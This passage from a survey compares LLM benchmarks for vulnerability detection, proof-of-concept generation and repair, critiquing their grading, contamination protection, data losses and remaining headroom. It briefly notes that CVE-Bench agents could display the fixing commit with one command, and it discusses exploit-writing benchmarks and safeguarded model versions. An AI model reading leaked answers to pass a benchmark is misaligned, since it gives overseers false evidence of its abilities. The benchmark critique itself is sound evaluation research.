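Zibaeirad and Vieira's table gives VulnLLMEval full marks on all six criteria. It gives SecLLMHolmes a cross for lacking novel data collection and another for relying on security experts, although those experts wrote the reference explanations that made it possible to grade a model's reasoning. A study of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) gets the same two crosses and a third for lacking real-world data. The table has no row for running the patches, which VulnLLMEval doesn't do.

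The tables in five other papers have similar gaps:

| New benchmark | What its table compares | What the table leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| VulnRepairEval | Grading with a real exploit | Number of items |
| PATCHEVAL | Age of the flaws, languages, executable tests | Protection against memorised fixes |
| CyberGym | Number of tasks and projects, unknown flaws found | Repair |
| CyberGym-E2E | Coverage from finding to repair, functional tests | Languages and types of flaw |
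| PatchBench | Altered code, four kinds of patch check | Finding flaws |

The last column of the table in VulnRepairEval, by Wang and colleagues, lists limitations. There is at least one in each of the ten rows for other work, but the entry for VulnRepairEval is "Strict and reproducible". The table has no column for size, and VulnRepairEval has only 23 items.

CyberGym appears in two tables that overlapping teams compiled using different criteria. In the 2025 table by Wang and colleagues, it has the most tasks and projects and is the only benchmark with a tick for finding unknown flaws. In the 2026 table by Shi and colleagues, who were presenting CyberGym's successor, it gets empty circles for patching, functional tests, a realistic environment for agents and coverage of the whole process.

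The tables also differ in what they count as a strength. VulnLLMEval's own table credits it for doing without expert labels. *PATCHEVAL* counts manual labelling as a strength because developers' commits often mix a fix with unrelated edits, and Liu and colleagues list expert labels first among VADER's distinguishing features.

These papers' claims about other benchmarks also need checking. *PATCHEVAL* describes Go, JavaScript and Python as unexplored by existing benchmarks, but its own table includes a benchmark called CVE-Bench that covers two of them. CyberGym's table lists 31 projects for BountyBench, while CyberGym-E2E's lists 25.

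### CVE-Bench and SEC-bench

Two unrelated benchmarks are called CVE-Bench. One is the set of 40 attacks on web applications discussed earlier. The other (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) tests vulnerability repair.

The repair benchmark has 509 CVEs from 120 popular GitHub projects in Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP. It takes the CVEs from the CVEfixes dataset and adds a unit test for each one that follows the steps of the exploit. The agent receives either a description of the flaw, the description and the file, or the description, file and function. On the Python flaws, GPT-4 in the SWE-agent harness repaired 14.1%, 17.8% and 21.2%, respectively. It failed mostly because it couldn't find the vulnerable code when it had only the description, and its patches mostly failed the test when it was also given the file and function.

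Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, criticise this CVE-Bench for reusing CVEfixes, whose labels are only 51% accurate. The label errors matter less for grading, because a test that carries out the exploit is better evidence of a flaw than a label. But the function names at the third level also come from CVEfixes, and a wrong name would send the agent to the wrong function.

CVE-Bench may also reveal some of its answers. In the paper's example, a flaw in the server management tool Ajenti, the description given to the agent includes the identifier of the commit that fixed the flaw. To prepare each task, the researchers clone the repository and switch to the version before the fix, but switching versions doesn't remove later commits from the copy. Unless the researchers remove them separately, the agent can display the fix with a single command. GPT-4's low scores suggest that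 it rarely did this, but a newer agent might.

The published results are also inconsistent. The repairs listed for the four languages add up to 233, or 46% of the 509 CVEs, but no language has a repair rate above 22%.

SEC-bench uses AI agents for most of the work that was done by hand for CVE-Bench. Lee and colleagues started with 38,201 vulnerability records and kept the 898 that had usable bug reports and sanitizer output. For each of these, one agent built the project, a second reproduced the flaw with a PoC, and a third isolated the fix. The agents succeeded in 82%, 39% and 69% of the cases that reached them, which left 200 flaws in C and C++ projects. Two of the researchers then inspected every item. They removed developers' patches from the bug reports and corrected 17 items whose patches didn't apply or didn't stop the PoC.

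SEC-bench has a PoC task and a repair task. For the PoC task, the sanitizer must report the right type of error at the expected location, so SEC-bench is stricter than CyberGym about which flaw the agent triggers. For the repair task, the patched program must compile and no longer fail on the original PoC.

This way of building a benchmark leaves out flaws that 2025 agents couldn't reproduce. Only two of the 48 candidates from PHP remained, mostly because the second agent failed on the others. Two projects, the multimedia package GPAC and the image editor ImageMagick, account for 74 of the 200 items.

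The scores also vary a lot between runs. When Lee and colleagues repeated one combination of model and harness five times on 80 items, its average repair rate was 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led GPT-4o by only 7.6 points in the same harness, so a single run of each can't show which is better. Lee and colleagues nevertheless consider the results of the five runs evidence that their figures are valid.

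### Ten benchmarks side by side

The next two tables compare ten benchmarks, mostly using facts from their own papers. SEC-bench has since grown to 300 tasks from 32 projects, according to *AgenticRepair* (2026), a paper on a repair agent that uses it.

| Benchmark | Task and size | Origin of the code | Protection against contamination | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul (2024) | Verdicts, 6,968 vulnerable functions plus safe ones | Functions from C and C++ projects | No exact copies, split by date | Fixing commits that pass one of two automatic rules |
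| SecLLMHolmes (2023) | Verdicts and explanations, 228 pieces of code | 48 hand-written, 30 real, 150 altered | Mostly new or altered code | Security experts |
| VulnLLMEval (2024) | Verdicts, CVE and CWE numbers, patches, 307 pairs | Linux kernel | New format for old code | Fixing commits, processed by a script |
| VADER (2025) | Explanation, classification, patch and test plan, 174 cases | Open-source projects in 15 languages | Reference patches written by experts | One expert, checked by another |
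| CVE-Bench, repair (2025) | Patches, 509 CVEs | 120 projects in Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP | None in the design | CVEfixes, plus hand-written tests |
| SEC-bench (2025) | PoCs and patches, 200 CVEs at first | C and C++ projects | Patches removed from bug reports | AI agents, checked by two authors |
| PATCHEVAL (2025) | Patches, 1,000 CVEs, 230 of them executable | Go, JavaScript and Python projects | Includes CVEs up to 2025 | CVE records, with unrelated edits removed by hand |
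| CyberGym (2025) | PoCs, 1,507 flaws | 188 projects, nearly all C and C++ | Scores compared before and after the training cutoff | OSS-Fuzz crashes and the commits that stopped them |
| CyberGym-E2E (2026) | Finding, PoC and patch, 920 flaws | 139 C and C++ projects | Same comparison | Same source, plus tests checked by experts |
| PatchBench (2026) | Patches, 213 tasks | 32 C and C++ projects | Old flaws moved to newer versions, code altered | OSS-Fuzz flaws with hand-checked reference patches |

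| Benchmark | Grader | Prompts or set-ups | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | Comparison with the label | Trained detectors and prompted models | F1, missed flaws at a fixed false alarm rate, pair outcomes |
| SecLLMHolmes | Label, then text similarity and GPT-4 for explanations | 17 prompts, some repeated ten times | Correct verdicts and explanations, consistency |
| VulnLLMEval | Label, text similarity for patches | Eight prompts, mostly for different tasks | Nine, including F1 and CodeBLEU |
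| VADER | At least two experts, unaware of which model answered | One prompt with a worked example | Points out of ten |
| CVE-Bench, repair | Unit test based on the exploit | Three levels of information, optional analysis tools | Repair rate, reasons for failure |
| SEC-bench | Sanitizer report | Three harnesses, three models | Success rate, cost |
| PATCHEVAL | PoC and functional tests for 230 CVEs | Location given or hidden, several prompts and harnesses | Repair rate |
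| CyberGym | Input must crash only the vulnerable version | Four levels of information, four harnesses | Success rate |
| CyberGym-E2E | PoC before and after the patch, project tests | With or without the PoC, limits on time and cost | Success rate at each stage |
| PatchBench | Many crashing and harmless inputs, project tests | 11 agents, with higher budgets for three | Pass rate for each check, cost |

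### More checking means fewer items

PrimeVul can have thousands of items because nobody has to run its code. Benchmarks that run the code lose most of their candidates along the way:

| Benchmark | Candidates | Final items | Main reasons for the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 38,201 records | 200 | Poor bug reports, flaws that agents couldn't reproduce |
| CyberGym-E2E | About 2,800 flaws | 615, later 920 | Unclear commit messages, no usable tests |
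| PATCHEVAL | 1,000 CVEs | 230 | No working PoC within two hours |
| VulnRepairEval | 448 CVEs | 23 | No public exploit that runs |

In CyberGym-E2E, about 1,200 flaws had a PoC that worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the fixed one. Also requiring tests of the program's normal behaviour roughly halved that number. Agents prepared the tests, but human experts rejected 26% of what the agents delivered.

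Losing items also makes the benchmark less representative, because a flaw is more likely to be kept if its project is easy to build, its bug report is detailed, and it causes a visible crash.

Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces sampling error but doesn't correct grading errors. PatchBench has 213 tasks, so its best score of 59.2% has a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the top three agents. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, and a score of 85.3% on it has a margin of about 1.8 points. But that score fell by 6.5 points when Ding and Wu checked which flaws the inputs had triggered. With a grading error that large, adding more tasks of the same kind would do little to make the score more accurate.

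### Why C and C++ dominate

Six of the ten benchmarks consist entirely or almost entirely of C and C++ code. This is mainly because sanitizers can detect memory errors automatically, and OSS-Fuzz has recorded thousands of such errors along with the inputs that trigger them. CyberGym also argues that memory errors account for over 70% of serious vulnerabilities, citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. These companies maintain browsers and operating systems with a lot of C and C++ code, so their figures don't represent software in general.

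*PATCHEVAL* reports that C and C++ account for about 25% of CVEs, JavaScript for 7.5%, Python for 6% and Go for 3%. It found five repair benchmarks with executable tests for C and C++, two for Java, and none for the other languages it considered. The benchmark count excludes CVE-Bench, whose code was not public at the time.

The C and C++ benchmarks also share much of their data. CyberGym takes 1,368 of its 1,507 flaws from ARVO, a collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz flaws. CyberGym-E2E draws on both ARVO and CyberGym, and Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from ARVO. Doing well on all three is therefore weaker evidence of a model's general skill than doing well on three independent benchmarks. Training a model on ARVO could raise its score on each of them, although PatchBench's alterations would limit the benefit there.

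OSS-Fuzz also finds all its flaws by running small test programs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the projects in CyberGym-E2E mostly process structured input such as image files. *AgenticRepair* prefers SEC-bench to ARVO because SEC-bench triggers flaws through the program's normal entry points, as a user or attacker would.

The benchmarks that cover web languages have other drawbacks. CVE-Bench and PATCHEVAL needed tests designed for each flaw, and VADER needs experts to read every answer.

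### Criteria that no benchmark combines

PatchBench has the strongest protection against memorised patches and the most thorough automatic grader of the ten benchmarks. However, it gives agents the PoC and the crash report, so it doesn't test whether they can find a flaw. CyberGym-E2E does test this, but it uses old public flaws in their original code. Both benchmarks cover only flaws that cause a crash.

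None of the ten benchmarks both runs the code and measures false alarms. PrimeVul and VulnLLMEval include repaired code and can measure how often a model wrongly calls it vulnerable, but they grade verdicts only against labels. In the six benchmarks that run code, every task contains a known flaw. Their builders could fairly easily measure false alarms by including some of the repaired versions they already have and letting the agent report that it found nothing. The agent would have to prove any flaw it reported by supplying an input that triggers it, as in AIxCC.

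AIxCC came closer to meeting all the criteria than any of these benchmarks. It used newly written flaws, tested both detection and repair, and penalised wrong submissions, but it had only 63 known flaws.

Protection against contamination is weak in most of the ten benchmarks. CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and SEC-bench rely partly on comparing scores on flaws from before and after a model's training cutoff. None of these comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, but the samples of newer flaws are small. SEC-bench used 15 older and 15 newer flaws per model, so its largest difference in success rates, 6.7 percentage points, amounts to a single flaw. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of older tasks and 5.6% of newer ones on CyberGym, and GPT-5.2 solved 21.7% of older tasks and 13.0% of newer ones on CyberGym-E2E. Claude models showed almost no difference on either benchmark. These results don't rule out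 that memorisation substantially raises some models' scores, and comparing scores after the test doesn't remove the memorised items.

### How much headroom is left?

A benchmark can meet every other criterion and still become useless for comparing models once they all score near the maximum. Headroom, the gap between the best current score and the best achievable one, should therefore be a criterion too. Several benchmarks have lost most of theirs within about a year:

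| Benchmark | Best score in its own paper | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench, repair | 34.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 97.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| CyberGym | 22.0% (GPT-5) | 86.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| CyberGym-E2E, whole process | 65.9% (GPT-5.4) | – |
| PatchBench | 59.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | – |

The SEC-bench scores are for 200 and 300 tasks, and GPT-5's CyberGym score is for a sample of 300. These differences are far too small to explain the gains.

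SEC-bench seems to have little headroom left largely because its grader is too lenient. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored the 97.3%, also stopped the original PoC in nearly all of PatchBench's tasks, and its PatchBench score fell only when Shen and colleagues applied further checks. A stricter grader might therefore restore some of SEC-bench's headroom without adding new vulnerabilities to the benchmark.

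CyberGym can no longer rank the leading models reliably. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1% and GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. GLM-5.3 later reached 85.3% in Ding and Wu's run, and GPT-5.5 reached 86.8% in NVIDIA's harness. Changing the harness can shift a score by more than the gaps between these models. The remaining failures are also weak evidence of what the models can't do, since in most of GLM-5.3's failures the input did crash the vulnerable version.

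AI companies have used CyberGym to report the abilities of models such as Claude, Kimi and GLM. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement highlights a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI explains in its account of the model's development that it was concerned about contamination, so it built an internal version of ExploitBench from flaws dated June to August 2026. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that collects the published scores, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the internal version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, down from 78.5% on the public version. The newer flaws clearly gave models room to improve again, but the drop doesn't measure memorisation, because the new tasks may also be harder.

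Models can soon score highly even on harder tasks. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor to SEC-bench in May 2026 because existing benchmarks relied on fuzzing test programs, descriptions of the target flaw or the reproduction of known flaws. Within months, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 79.1% on the new benchmark and GPT-6 Astra 85.4%, according to noze.

Withholding information from agents can leave more room for improvement and make the differences between models much clearer. In CyberGym-E2E's repair-only setting, where agents receive the PoC and the crash log, the three newest models tested scored between 83.0% and 87.1%. When they had to find the flaw themselves, the same models scored between 37.9% and 65.9%.

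A low score shows that a benchmark has headroom only if the tasks are solvable and the models tested are current. The best scores on PATCHEVAL (23.0%) and CVE-Bench (21.2%) come from models that are now out of date, so they don't show how much headroom is left. PatchBench offers better evidence because its 213 tasks include 67 that none of the 11 agents solved, although each task has a reference patch that passes the checks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

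Apparent headroom also depends on which version of the model is tested. noze notes that OpenAI measured its highest cybersecurity scores without the safeguards that apply to the public product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos is available to approved organisations. If Fable refuses tasks that Mythos would solve, a low score for Fable reflects its safeguards rather than the model's limits.
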